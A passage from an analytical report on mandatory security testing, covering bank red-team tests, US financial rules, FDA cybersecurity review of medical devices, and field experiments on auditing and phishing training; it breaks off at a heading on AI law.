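The two explanations predict different results when a bank is tested again. If the bank left the causes in place, the new testers should get in by similar means and with similar effort. If it fixed the causes, they should need more time and more leg-ups, and the defenders should notice them sooner. The published summaries cannot settle this because each covers only the firms in that year's cycle, so three similar lists could come from three different groups of banks.

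The findings are elementary, which somewhat favours the first explanation. After a decade of tests, one would expect the easiest routes to have become rarer and the findings more technical, at least among firms tested repeatedly. But this is a guess, because the summaries do not show how often each weakness occurred. The Bank probably has the information to give a better answer. CBEST testers assess how well each firm detects and responds to attacks, so the Bank could publish average scores for first and second tests without naming any firms.

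### Central banks' own evaluations

Authorities elsewhere in Europe speak well of the tests but have published little about their effects. The FSB's review called the Dutch framework a market-leading practice. It relied on discussions with the Dutch authorities and their answers to a questionnaire, and it did not compare tested banks with untested ones. It also noted that cyber-related losses reported by Dutch banks doubled between 2018 and 2020, while the voluntary tests were under way. That doesn't show that the tests failed, since attacks were increasing and losses could have been larger without the tests.

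Firms in Denmark have taken the tests since 2019. Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), a summary of a discussion among officials and financial firms, quotes one official's view that live tests provide insights that traditional testing cannot, and help senior managers understand what is at stake. Danmarks Nationalbank's *The threat landscape requires continuous efforts to strengthen cyber resilience* reports that survey responses indicate a high level of resilience, but these responses, like those to the British questionnaire of 2013, record what firms believe about their defences.

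Outpost24, a company that supplies intelligence for these tests, covers six years of Dutch tests in its slides *Cyber Resilience Day Tales from the Trenches*. The slides credit outside intelligence with preventing tunnel vision in banks' own teams and making new scenarios possible. They also say that the intelligence can become repetitive and add too little value when a bank is tested again, and that the reports are often too long. Because Outpost24 has a commercial interest in this work, its criticisms are more persuasive than its praise. They suggest that a regulator should check whether a second test examines anything new or merely updates the first one's report.

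### The first compulsory tests of 2025 and 2026

The detailed EU rules took effect in July 2025, and by June 2026 authorities had notified about 80 banking groups that they must conduct tests, according to Eurofi. If each group conducts one test every three years, there will be about 27 tests a year, roughly twice the number in Britain's 2025 summary. A bank that received its notice in late 2025 could easily still be working on its test in December 2026. No EU authority seems to have published combined results yet.

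The early reports are mostly about delays. MyBusinessFuture's *DORA Threat-Led-Penetration-Tests Q1 2026* (2026), an article on the first German tests, says the intelligence phase caused the main delays because providers had to adapt profiles of real attackers to each institution. A headline on the page says German banks flunked, which is misleading because these tests have no pass mark. The article is also weak evidence of how the tests went across Germany. But a shortage of good intelligence is plausible when one law creates demand from dozens of banks at once, and it could lead to the repetitive reports that Outpost24 described.

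### Two American rules and a choice

Two US rules require cheaper tests of many more firms. New York's Department of Financial Services requires most companies it licenses to run a penetration test at least once a year, from inside and outside their networks. They must also scan their systems as often as their own risk assessments call for and fix weaknesses promptly, starting with the riskiest. Qualified employees may run the penetration test. The rule does not require secrecy, threat intelligence or 12 weeks of attack, and small firms are exempt.

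The Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule covers financial businesses outside the banking system, such as mortgage brokers, car dealers that arrange loans, and tax preparers. Since June 2023 it has required them to use either effective continuous monitoring or a combination of yearly penetration tests and vulnerability assessments at least every six months. Firms that hold information on fewer than 5,000 consumers are exempt from this requirement.

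New York's original 2017 rule offered almost the same choice, but the state removed it in a November 2023 amendment. Since April 2024, covered firms have had to run the yearly test however good their monitoring is.

The choice assumes that continuous monitoring can find roughly what a penetration test would. It can find known flaws in standard software sooner. Even a perfect scan every six months leaves such a flaw undetected for three months on average, while a daily check would catch it within a day. But monitoring is much less likely to detect a mistake in a company's own software.

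First American, a large title insurer, made a mistake of this kind. Anyone with a link to one document on its website could read other people's documents by changing a number in the address. According to New York's charges, the flaw dated from 2014, and the company's own penetration testers found it in December 2018. First American misjudged its severity and left it open until the journalist Brian Krebs reported it in May 2019. The company later paid New York $1 million to settle. A system that watched for changes could have recorded the original software update without anyone realising that it exposed hundreds of millions of documents. The case therefore supports requiring penetration tests, as long as companies also have to act on the results.

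The choice also assumes that a firm can tell whether its monitoring works without anyone attacking it. But a firm whose alarms stay silent all year may have had no intruders, or it may have missed them. The British tests give good reason to doubt the assumption too, since they found poorly tuned alarms and gaps in monitoring at some of the country's most important financial firms, which have far larger security teams than a car dealer.

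The Federal Trade Commission's approach is still defensible for a small broker that uses only standard software and would otherwise spend its budget on a superficial yearly test. It is much harder to defend for a lender that builds its own customer website, because it lets the lender choose monitoring and never ask anyone to try to break in.

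## From 2022: security testing as a condition of selling medical devices

Makers of connected medical devices have less freedom than the lenders under the Safeguards Rule, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a device off the market. Since March 2023 it has been able to do so for weak security alone, and its reviewers now expect a penetration test report before they clear a connected device. Hospitals may use the device for a decade afterward, but no law requires anyone to repeat the penetration test.

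### Voluntary guidance from 2014

The FDA issued its first guidance on the security of new devices in 2014 and a companion on devices already in use in 2016, according to *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the current version by the consultancy Innolitics. Both were only advice, although the danger was already clear. In July 2015 the FDA urged hospitals to stop using Hospira's Symbiq infusion pump because an intruder on the hospital's network could take control of it and change a patient's dose. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware hit hospital systems and medical devices around the world. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reported that the FDA drafted new guidance in 2018 and started again in 2022 with a draft more than five times as long.

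Longer guidance did not give reviewers more power. According to PubKGroup, a legal news service, the health department's inspector general found that the FDA's checklists for screening applications did not cover cybersecurity and that its review template had no specific security questions. Reviewers often asked for missing security documents anyway, but to object to a weakness they found, they had to connect it to the device's safety or effectiveness. Craven (2025), in *MedCon*, a conference report, quotes Chris Reed of the device maker Medtronic as saying that this was often hard. A company could reply, for example, that nobody had shown how an outdated encryption method would hurt a patient.

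Congress removed that obstacle on 29 December 2022 by adding section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. As Reed put it, the FDA "can now just say you have bad cybersecurity".

### What the law requires and what the FDA recommends

Section 524B, codified in the U.S. Code as *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, applies to a "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA interprets "can connect" broadly, so a USB port is enough even if the maker never intended the device to go online.

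The law does not mention penetration testing, but the FDA recommends it in its current guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026). DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) describes the guidance as a minor update, issued in February 2026 to match new quality management rules.

| Subject | Section 524B requires | The guidance recommends |
|---|---|---|
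| Flaws that emerge after sale | A plan to monitor and address them in a reasonable time, including procedures for disclosure | Named staff, a timetable for patches and periodic security testing |
| Secure design | Processes that give reasonable assurance of security | A threat model, diagrams of the system and tests of each protection |
| Updates | Regular updates for known unacceptable flaws, and updates as soon as possible for critical ones | Records of how long repairs take to develop and install |
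| Software components | A list of them, including commercial and open-source software | The level of support and end-of-support date for each one |
| Penetration testing | Nothing specific | A report submitted before sale |

Section 524B also lets the FDA add requirements by regulation. The agency could presumably make penetration tests compulsory this way, but it does not seem to have used the power.

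### The evidence for one infusion pump

Suppose a company wants to sell an infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's vein. The pump receives a table of maximum doses over Wi-Fi from a hospital server, and it warns the nurse if someone enters a dose above the limit.

The company starts with a threat model, a structured account of who might attack the pump, how, and what would stop them. The guidance advises it to assume that an attacker controls the hospital's network and can alter, block or replay messages. Such an attacker could send a false table with a morphine limit ten times too high, and the pump would accept a mistyped dose without a warning. The same server might supply 500 pumps, so the company also has to analyse an attack that harms many patients at once. It rates each threat by how easily someone could exploit the weakness rather than by how often that has happened,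 because an attack can be easy even if nobody has tried it yet.

Next, the company tests each protection. If the pump is supposed to accept only tables with a valid digital signature, the company might send it an unsigned table, a table altered after signing, and last year's table with its genuine signature. The pump should reject all three. A pump that checked the signature but not the date would accept last year's limits.

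Vulnerability testing is a search for problems that may be missing from the threat model. In fuzz testing, the company sends the pump thousands of malformed messages to see whether it crashes. The company also scans for known flaws, searches the software for built-in passwords, and checks whether minor weaknesses combine into a serious one.

Penetration testers are then given a pump, a server and three weeks. They might open the case, read a technician's password from a memory chip and discover that it works on every pump of that model, which would let them change the dose limits directly. The pump could have this flaw and still pass every signature test, because the attack doesn't involve sending it a table.

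The FDA wants the report to describe the testers' expertise and independence from the designers, and the testing's scope, duration, methods and findings. Company staff may do the testing if they are independent enough. If an outside firm does it, the company should submit that firm's original report, which makes it harder to leave out an embarrassing finding. The company should also explain any finding it does not fix. If it postpones a repair to a later version, it should say when that version will arrive and whether pumps sold in the meantime will get it.

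The FDA therefore sees the test report itself, whereas in the payment card industry the report usually goes only to an assessor hired by the merchant. But the FDA reviews documents and does not attack the pump itself, so a reviewer can notice that a test lasted three days or left out the server, but can't easily tell that a weak tester missed the technician's password.

### Why companies follow non-binding advice

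Most new devices that need FDA review reach the US market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. If the evidence is incomplete, the FDA can send an Additional Information letter and put the review on hold until the maker answers. If the answer is inadequate, the FDA can find the device not equivalent, and the maker can't sell it.

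In one example from the guidance, a company applies to sell software that relays alarms to a nursing station but lacks the encryption needed against a recently identified threat. The FDA may ask for more test data. If the data are inadequate, it would likely reject the software because nurses rely on accurate alarms.

A company may legally meet section 524B without following the guidance, but the section requires "reasonable assurance" without defining it, and the guidance is the best description of what reviewers will accept. A company that skips the penetration test has to persuade a reviewer that it wasn't necessary, while the device earns no revenue. Most companies will find it cheaper to run the test. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) advises companies to check that their practices meet the FDA's expectations, even though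 the recommendations are not binding.

This arrangement lets the FDA revise guidance much faster than it could revise a regulation, and expect less from a simple thermometer than from a pump. The disadvantage is that much depends on the individual reviewer. At the conference Craven covered, Axel Wirth of the security company MedCrypt warned that not every reviewer is a cybersecurity expert and that a checklist may miss what is unusual about a particular device.

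Companies have also lacked an agreed method for the test. The Medical Device Innovation Consortium (MDIC), a partnership of industry and US health agencies, says manufacturers had a patchwork of methods from different vendors. About three years after the law took effect, MDIC published a guide to penetration testing, written with FDA specialists, that covers scope, choosing testers and handling findings.

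Manufacturers and hospitals may find it hard to agree because they want different things from a test. According to the University of Minnesota's Center for Medical Device Cybersecurity, manufacturers prefer free-form penetration tests, separate from their formal design checks, while hospitals want tests strict enough to confirm that the promised protections exist. A fixed procedure would let hospitals compare two pumps, but testers who followed it too closely might never open the case and find the password.

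### What reviewers object to

The FDA does not publish its letters to companies, so the best evidence comes from consultants who help answer them. Espinosa's *Top FDA Cybersecurity Deficiencies* reviews more than 30 letters that his company, Blue Goat Cyber, worked on up to August 2026.

| Problem raised | Share of letters |
|---|---|
| Incomplete list of software components | 90% |
| Protections described too vaguely | 70% |
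| Missing security information for users | 70% |
| Security and penetration testing | 70% |
| Faulty risk assessment | 60% |
| Incomplete threat model | 40% |

The objections about testing suggest that some reviewers read the reports closely. Reviewers rejected vulnerability scans that companies had presented as penetration tests, and an argument that a wireless, cloud-connected device did not need a penetration test. They also objected when the test scope left out part of the system and when a company had not dealt with a finding that its own report rated medium.

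MedCrypt's *Navigating the 2026 FDA Cybersecurity Landscape* (2026) describes the same trend. It says that reviewers query unresolved findings, even those rated low-risk, and expect proof of a retest after a company repairs a high-risk flaw. If this is accurate, FDA reviewers are using their letters to companies to apply much the same repair-and-retest rule that the card industry wrote into its standard.

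Both companies sell help with FDA applications, and their clients may not be typical. Espinosa counted only applications that had received a letter, so the table can't show how often reviewers object to testing across all applications. His percentages are all multiples of ten, so they are probably rounded.

Other objections are mostly about paperwork. Reed said the most common problem at Medtronic was that reviewers could not find required evidence that was already in the application. Medtronic now submits a table that matches its documents to the reviewer's checklist, and objections have become the exception. The table saves time but doesn't make the devices more secure. Wirth had seen rejections for a more substantive reason, outdated encryption.

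Outright refusals are harder to count, because the FDA does not seem to publish the number of devices it has turned down over security. According to RAPS, the FDA said it would not refuse to accept applications before 1 October 2023 solely because security information was missing. Since that date, its electronic form for 510(k) applications has triggered a hold if the security section is incomplete, as FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* explains. Blue Goat Cyber advertises more than 275 applications without a cybersecurity rejection. If that is accurate, reviewers' objections usually lead to more work rather than a ban, at least for companies that pay for help. That would be a good sign if the aim is to get devices fixed, but it would also happen if better paperwork were enough to satisfy reviewers.

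### Years of use after one test

After the sale, the maker must keep up its security processes and provide updates, and failing to do so is a prohibited act under federal law. Section 524B requires regular updates on a "reasonably justified" cycle and updates for critical flaws "as soon as possible", but unlike the US government's rules for cloud services, it sets no repair deadlines in days. The 2016 guidance, by contrast, offers makers relief from a reporting duty if they tell customers about a serious flaw within 30 days and fix it within 60, among other conditions.

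None of these duties requires repeated adversarial testing. The guidance recommends security testing after release at intervals based on risk, such as yearly, but a vulnerability scan could count as "security testing". The FDA also loses its main leverage over the maker once it clears the device, and regains it only when the maker needs another clearance.

Adding wireless features to a medical device or changing how users log in may require a new application to the FDA with full security evidence. A change of sterilisation method may also need review, but the company can then submit a much shorter account of the device's security. Most updates that only improve security don't need a new application, so makers can release them quickly, but nobody at the FDA then checks whether an update has introduced a new weakness.

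As a result, a pump that never changes may never be tested again, even as attackers develop new techniques. A single test also misses many flaws. In the university network experiment described earlier, a professional had at most about a 14% chance of finding a given flaw. If the same were true of pumps, one test before sale would miss about 86% of the flaws. Ten more yearly tests by different testers would reduce that to about 19%, assuming each test was independent. The figures will differ for pumps, but repeated testing would find flaws the first test missed.

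Fixing a flaw in pumps already in use requires the maker to write an update and hospitals to install it on machines that may be attached to patients. The FDA recommends that makers record the share of known flaws they have patched, how long each patch took, and how long it then took to reach devices in the field. It asks for these figures in new applications and in the annual reports that makers of some high-risk devices submit. If the FDA published averages, outsiders could see how quickly patches reach devices in use.

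### Devices from before the law

Section 524B does not apply to applications that the FDA received before 29 March 2023. If the FDA cleared a pump in 2020, the company can keep selling new units without meeting the section's requirements until it makes a change that needs review. The FDA can still use its general power over unsafe devices, including old ones, but to do so it must again link the security weakness to the device's safety or effectiveness.

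Old devices are a large part of the problem. In 2022 the security company Palo Alto Networks examined data on more than 200,000 infusion pumps in hospitals and reported that 75% had known security gaps. The company sells products that protect such devices, and attackers can't use every known gap. Still, most of these pumps will probably stay in use until they wear out.

The Minnesota centre recommends periodic penetration tests for all devices, including old ones, until the last unit is retired. This would close the gap, but it could leave hospitals with difficult choices. If testers break into a 12-year-old pump that its maker can no longer update, the hospital would at least know that it has to isolate the pump, replace it or accept the risk.

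### Too early to see an effect on patients

GAO's *Medical Device Cybersecurity*, published in December 2023, nine months after section 524B took effect, reports the health department's view that available data on hospital incidents do not show that device flaws were commonly exploited. The department was still concerned about devices because they can threaten hospital networks and patients. Industrial Cyber's *GAO recommends FDA, CISA update agreement to address medical device cybersecurity challenges* adds that the FDA had limited authority over older devices, though the agency had taken steps to reduce the risk. FedScoop reports that FDA officials had not yet identified a need for more authority.

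GAO's only recommendation was a modest one, that the FDA and CISA (which also warns the public about flaws in devices) update their five-year-old agreement on working together. They have since done so, according to the trade magazine 24x7.

If attackers rarely exploited device flaws before the law, even an excellent law would hardly change the number of incidents. The data may also be incomplete, because many older devices keep poor records of who has logged in. A hospital recovering from ransomware might not discover that the intruder came in through a pump.

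Recalls and public warnings are also hard to interpret, whether their numbers rise or fall. Section 524B requires makers to plan for disclosing flaws and to list their software components. When someone discovers a flaw in a widely used component, a maker with a good list can quickly identify every affected product, and one flaw may lead to dozens of warnings. The number of warnings could therefore rise after 2023 because makers were detecting more flaws, even if the devices had become safer.

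A simple before-and-after comparison would also mix up old and new designs. In April 2023, a month after the law took effect, US agencies warned that some of Illumina's gene sequencing machines had a flaw rated 10 out of 10 for severity. The comparison would count this warning in the "after" period, although the machines were designed before the law took effect.

New designs spread slowly, too. If hospitals replace a tenth of their pumps each year, at most 37% of the pumps in use in December 2026 were bought after the law took effect, and many of those will be older models. A more informative study would compare how long the same testers take to break into pumps cleared before and after March 2023, but nobody seems to have published one.

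### The Illumina settlement

Illumina's security problems also led to a fraud case. In July 2025 it agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act, which lets the US government recover money from companies that submit false claims for payment. The government alleged that Illumina had sold federal agencies sequencing machines with vulnerable software while lacking an adequate security programme, according to the Department of Justice's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*. Bloomberg Government's *Illumina, DOJ Reach $9.8 Million False Claims Act Settlement* (2025) reports further allegations that Illumina falsely claimed to follow cybersecurity standards and gave too little support to its product security staff.

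The settlement is not a finding that the allegations were true. It also provides little evidence of how well section 524B works, because the sales ran from 24 February 2016 to 28 September 2023, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, and all but the last six months came before the section took effect. The government used a general fraud law that depends on what a company tells its customers and covers only claims for government money, so a company that sold the same machines only to private laboratories, with no government money involved, would not have faced this case.

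The case does suggest a way to detect ritual testing. It began with a whistleblower, Illumina's former director of platform management, who received $1.9 million, about 19% of the settlement. An FDA reviewer sees the documents a company chooses to submit, but an employee may know the company is ignoring its testers' findings. The False Claims Act gives that employee a financial reason to come forward.

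Section 524B could make such cases easier to bring. Morgan Lewis (2025), a law firm that advises companies on this risk, links the new requirements to enforcement under the fraud law. A company might promise the FDA yearly penetration tests, never run them, and sell the device to a veterans' hospital. Prosecutors could then compare its conduct with a written promise. They would still have to prove that the falsehood mattered to the purchase and that the company knew about it.

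### The proposed rule for hospitals

In January 2025 the US health department separately proposed requiring hospitals, insurers and their contractors to run a penetration test at least every 12 months and a vulnerability scan at least every six. The proposal would amend the security rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which protects patients' electronic records. The existing rule requires these organisations to analyse risks and evaluate their safeguards periodically, but doesn't specify a penetration test.

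The public comment period ended in March 2025. Hospital groups asked the Trump administration to withdraw the proposal, largely because of its cost, which the department had estimated at about $9 billion in the first year. The government's regulatory agenda later listed May 2026 as the target for a final rule. The rule still appears to be a proposal, which would mean that the yearly test is not yet a federal requirement for hospitals.

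If the department adopted it, the yearly test could cover pumps that section 524B does not, because a hospital's network includes devices of every age. But hospitals would have good reason to keep testers away from a pump that is treating a patient, and some might exclude all pumps from the test. The rule would work better if hospitals had to let testers attack spare pumps of each model, set up the same way as those on the wards.

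## What controlled and statistical studies find about required testing

Nobody seems to have published a study that isolates the effect of mandatory penetration tests on breaches, though the US health department has proposed making hospitals pay for a test every year. The best causal evidence comes from two randomised experiments, but one is about pollution and the other is about phishing. Some statistical studies cover security rules directly, but it is hard to separate the effect of testing from the effects of the rules' other requirements.

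### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. For most of them, a private auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. To guard against lenient auditing, the scheme barred audit firms from serving the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify a firm that filed false reports. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit that should have cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably skipping the measurements.

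*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator at 473 plants. About half the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers picked the auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a common pool. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers'.

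Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The reforms cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The reformed plants also became cleaner. Six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The researchers argue that the extreme readings were real, since those plants had long records of violations.

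Almost all the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator used severe penalties mainly against the dirtiest plants, so the others had little reason to clean up even when reports were honest. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in over 70% of cases. For plants just above the limit, it did so in less than 10%.

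Gujarat's regulator made random assignment of auditors a requirement in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

### Would security assessors respond the same way?

Merchants, cloud providers and British banks all choose and pay the firms that test or assess them, which creates much the same conflict of interest. The experiment also casts doubt on some milder remedies, such as changing testers between tests, which the Bank of England encourages. Gujarat already required plants to change auditors, and the false reports continued.

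It is less clear which reforms a security regulator should copy, because the researchers tested them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay for auditors began, which suggests that the pay mattered, but it began at the same time for every plant in the reformed group. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms depend on each other. For example, if plants can still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even when someone checks their readings.

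Checking a tester's work is also harder in security. Two engineers who measure the same chimney's emissions a few days apart should get similar numbers, but two honest penetration testers may find different flaws, as the professionals in the university network experiment did. A regulator that sent in a second tester and punished the first for every missed flaw would punish nearly every tester.

A planted flaw would be a fairer check, because the regulator would know what the tester should have found. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical argument for such checks, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. The experiment on payment card scanners similarly used planted flaws, and its results suggest that some assessors would fail.

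Even honest reports may not lead to repairs unless the regulator acts on them. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a factory's electricity. FedRAMP, by contrast, authorised GCC High despite its reviewers' doubts, and better assessors would not have changed that decision.

### Simulated phishing at a US hospital system

In a simulated phishing test, an organisation sends its own staff deceptive emails and records who clicks. Those who click usually see a short lesson. This is adversarial testing of people instead of machines, and many organisations do it partly to satisfy regulators or insurers. The US health department recommends monthly tests for medium and large healthcare organisations.

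*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight monthly rounds of phishing tests on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. The hospital system randomly divided the employees into five groups. Four groups received different kinds of training when they clicked a link in a test email, and the fifth saw only an error page.

Training helped very little. On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group. Suppose an attacker sends 50 employees an email that would fool 10% of untrained staff. If each person decides independently, the attacker has a 99.5% chance of getting at least one click. Training that cuts the click rate by 1.7 points, to 8.3%, lowers that chance to 98.7%.

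One reason is that few people paid attention to the lesson. Staff left more than half the training sessions within ten seconds and completed only 24%. Employees who completed an interactive lesson were later 19% less likely to click than those who started one without finishing, but people who finish lessons may be more careful to begin with.

The hospital system also required security training once a year. Employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months earlier. This comparison was not randomised and could miss a benefit that lasts longer than a year, but it provides no evidence that retaking the course each year makes people less likely to click.

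Earlier field experiments give mixed results. Lain and colleagues (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, studied about 14,000 employees of one company over 15 months and found that voluntary training after a click did not help and may even have made people more likely to click again. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) lists a smaller experiment with 355 university students and staff in which mindfulness training reduced susceptibility to phishing. The larger experiments deserve more weight because they tested the kind of training that companies buy.

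These results are about training, though, and don't show whether the tests themselves are useful. Everyone at UC San Diego Health received the simulated emails, including the group without training, so there was no untested group for comparison. A later experiment by Lain's team, which Ho and colleagues describe, found that a warning about the consequences of failing again worked as well as a lesson. A test might therefore help simply by reminding people that phishing exists. Security staff could also use test results to decide which accounts need better protection, which would reduce the harm from a click without changing how often people click.

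The experiment also shows how easily an organisation could mistake an easier test for better security. An email about an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, while one about vacation policy fooled 30.8%. A company that used the vacation email one year and the password email the next could report a 94% drop in its click rate even if its staff had learned nothing, and a rule that requires only a falling click rate would reward it.

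### Breach counts before and after new rules

*What Work?*, Grindal's 2021 dissertation, comes closest to measuring the effect of mandates directly. It looks for changes in reported data breaches after four US government interventions. Three had no visible effect: a Massachusetts data security law, a federal health technology law, and the Federal Trade Commission's case against Wyndham Hotels. The fourth, New York's cybersecurity rule for financial companies, includes penetration testing. Grindal estimates that this rule led to about 27 fewer breaches in the following year.

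That result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about penetration tests, because the New York rule covers many other safeguards and at the time let companies use continuous monitoring instead of a yearly test. One positive result out of four could also be luck. If none of the interventions worked and each analysis had a 5% chance of a false positive, there would be a 19% chance of at least one false positive.

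The result also can't settle how often companies should test. In *Cybersecurity Requirements for Financial Services Companies* (2023), the financial industry associations SIFMA and BPI asked New York to change the minimum frequency of several duties, including the penetration test, from yearly to once every three years. New York kept the yearly test. Under the exposure formula, tripling the interval also triples the average time to discovery if each test is equally good, which supports New York's choice. But no study has compared breaches at companies on the two schedules.

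Dinerman (2024), in *A Quantitative Study Assessing the Impact of Financial Sector Safeguards Rules*, compares financial companies with companies in other industries from 2005 to 2020. The dissertation reports a significant difference in the likelihood and severity of breaches and concludes, with some caveats, that the rules can work. The data end before June 2023, when the Federal Trade Commission's penetration testing requirement took effect. They also start after the original rules, which date from the early 2000s, so the rules' effect is hard to separate from other differences between financial companies and the rest.

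*The Effects of Privacy Regulation on the Supply of Stolen Data* (Frailey, 2024) reports a much larger effect, attributing a 60% reduction in a measure of stolen data to the European Union's general privacy law. That law governs how organisations collect and store personal data. The reduction may have occurred because organisations kept less data, in which case testing would explain little of it.

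This kind of research can also produce contradictory results. Economists using similar before-and-after comparisons to study US breach disclosure laws have found both a significant reduction in breaches and no reduction. Regulators should not rely on the New York estimate until at least one independent study has replicated it.

### Compliant hospitals and audited code

Other researchers compare organisations that comply or undergo testing with those that don't. *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013) analyses data from 243 hospitals, using a statistical model in which compliance and breaches can affect each other. Among hospitals with mature security operations, breaches reduced compliance, but compliance did not affect actual security.

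The first result suggests that a breach can itself lower a company's compliance rating, which is another reason to doubt the card industry's claim that no breached company was compliant.

The study is limited as evidence on testing because it measured compliance as the hospitals perceived it, and federal health privacy rules did not specify a penetration test. The result also applies only to mature hospitals. A hospital that has never kept a list of its computers might gain much more from a required checklist. *Security Practices and Regulatory Compliance in the Healthcare Industry* (Kwon and Johnson, 2012) surveyed 204 hospitals about 17 security practices, but it also measured perceived compliance, so it can't show which practices prevent breaches.

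Blockchain projects have a more public record, because many publish their security audits and thefts from them are hard to hide. They run on smart contracts, programs that hold and move money automatically, and may hire a firm to search the code for flaws before launch. Lyandres (2024) studied more than 4,000 such projects and found no significant association between having an audit at launch and later breaches or losses. However, the audits were voluntary, and projects with more at stake may have been more likely to buy them, which could hide a real benefit.

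*The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) compared 23,818 audit findings with 218 thefts and other attacks that cost about $7.8 billion. At least 105 of the affected projects had been audited. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how common audits were. If about half of all projects had been audited, the number is what we would expect if audits were useless, but if 90% had been, audited projects were much safer than the rest.

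Phishing and stolen private keys, the secret codes that control an account, accounted for 44% of the money lost but almost none of the audit findings. This is largely because auditors review code, not the security of employees' laptops. Without the $1.44 billion theft from the exchange Bybit, the share of losses drops to 31%.

Three of the most common kinds of finding, including logic errors, made up about 38% of findings but only 4% of losses. This gap could mean that auditors spend their time on harmless flaws, or that they catch most of the dangerous logic errors and the projects fix them before anyone can steal anything. Beyer, who works for an audit firm, warns that the findings and the attacks come from different populations. The data support widening the scope of these audits, but they don't show that the code reviews are a waste of money.

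Insurers could provide better comparisons, since they ask customers about their security and later see which ones make claims. But insurers can refuse companies with poor security or charge them more, so their customers are not typical. Customers also fill in the security questionnaires themselves, and an insurer or broker that sells security services has an interest in showing that those services work.

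Even an honest analysis that found fewer insurance claims among customers that run yearly penetration tests could mislead, because those customers may also take other precautions. Ho and colleagues cite a study of 7,089 Korean organisations in which those that spent more time on security training had fewer incidents, but their own randomised experiment found that one common form of training did very little. The most likely reason for the difference is that organisations that take training seriously are also more careful in other ways.

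### Problems that remain under full compliance

In *Compliance Cautions* (2020), Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues asked what could still go wrong if an organisation followed a standard to the letter. Six researchers divided up three US standards, for federal tax data, payment cards and the electric grid, and read them line by line. They recorded 148 problems, 81 of them in the tax standard.

Four outside experts then checked 49 of the problems. They confirmed 36 from their own experience, called 10 plausible and rejected 3. The confirmation rate of about three-quarters may not apply to all 148 problems, because the researchers gave priority to the most serious ones. The panel was also small, and only one expert reviewed the card standard. But all four worked in compliance and had little reason to exaggerate its faults.

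Some of the problems were omissions. The tax standard included steps for restoring a system from a backup after an attack, but none for checking whether the backup was infected too. It also required reviews after a "significant change" without defining the term, so an organisation could avoid a review by calling every change insignificant. Ten problems in the card standard, then at version 3.2, involved required actions with no deadline.

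The experts said that auditors used the standards as checklists. New York City's compliance team spent about four months preparing for a single tax data inspection. But the city also had protections that the standard didn't require, such as an alert whenever someone connected a new device to its network. Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues (2022) report in *Above and Beyond* that organisations often add their own measures to fill gaps in compliance programmes. If these organisations suffer fewer breaches, the extra measures may be the reason.

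Stevens and colleagues show that some failures come from the rule itself, and that an assessor who checks every line correctly will not find them. They did not measure breaches, so they can't say how much harm the rule's gaps cause.

### Which links have evidence

The evidence gets weaker at each step from a finding to fewer breaches.

Studies provide direct evidence that testers find real weaknesses, and that any single tester or scanner misses many. The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence that honest reporting depends on who picks, pays and checks the assessor, although nobody has repeated it with security firms. The experiment also shows that honest reports can lead to repairs when penalties are severe. In security, the evidence on repairs is mostly descriptive, such as Verizon's figures on missing retests and the weaknesses that British testers keep finding at banks. No experiment seems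 to have compared repair deadlines, or mandates with and without a retest.

Much less is known about whether the repairs stop attackers. Beyer cites an earlier study of 23,327 smart contracts that automated tools had flagged as vulnerable. Attackers had exploited fewer than 2% of them. Repairing most of these contracts would not have prevented an attack. The few repairs that mattered could have saved a great deal of money, but it is hard to identify them in advance.

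Studies of the last step, whether testing leads to fewer breaches, have only looked at whole packages of rules. This is partly because serious breaches are rare. If 10% of firms suffered one each year and testing cut this to 5%, researchers would need about 430 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Only about 80 European banking groups face compulsory tests. If the authorities chose the testing order at random, the banks still waiting would make a good comparison group, but we would expect two breaches among the 40 tested banks and four among the 40 waiting, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To measure the effect on breaches, researchers would need a mandate that covers thousands of firms and a regulator willing to phase it in at random.

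## From 2023: testing duties in AI law

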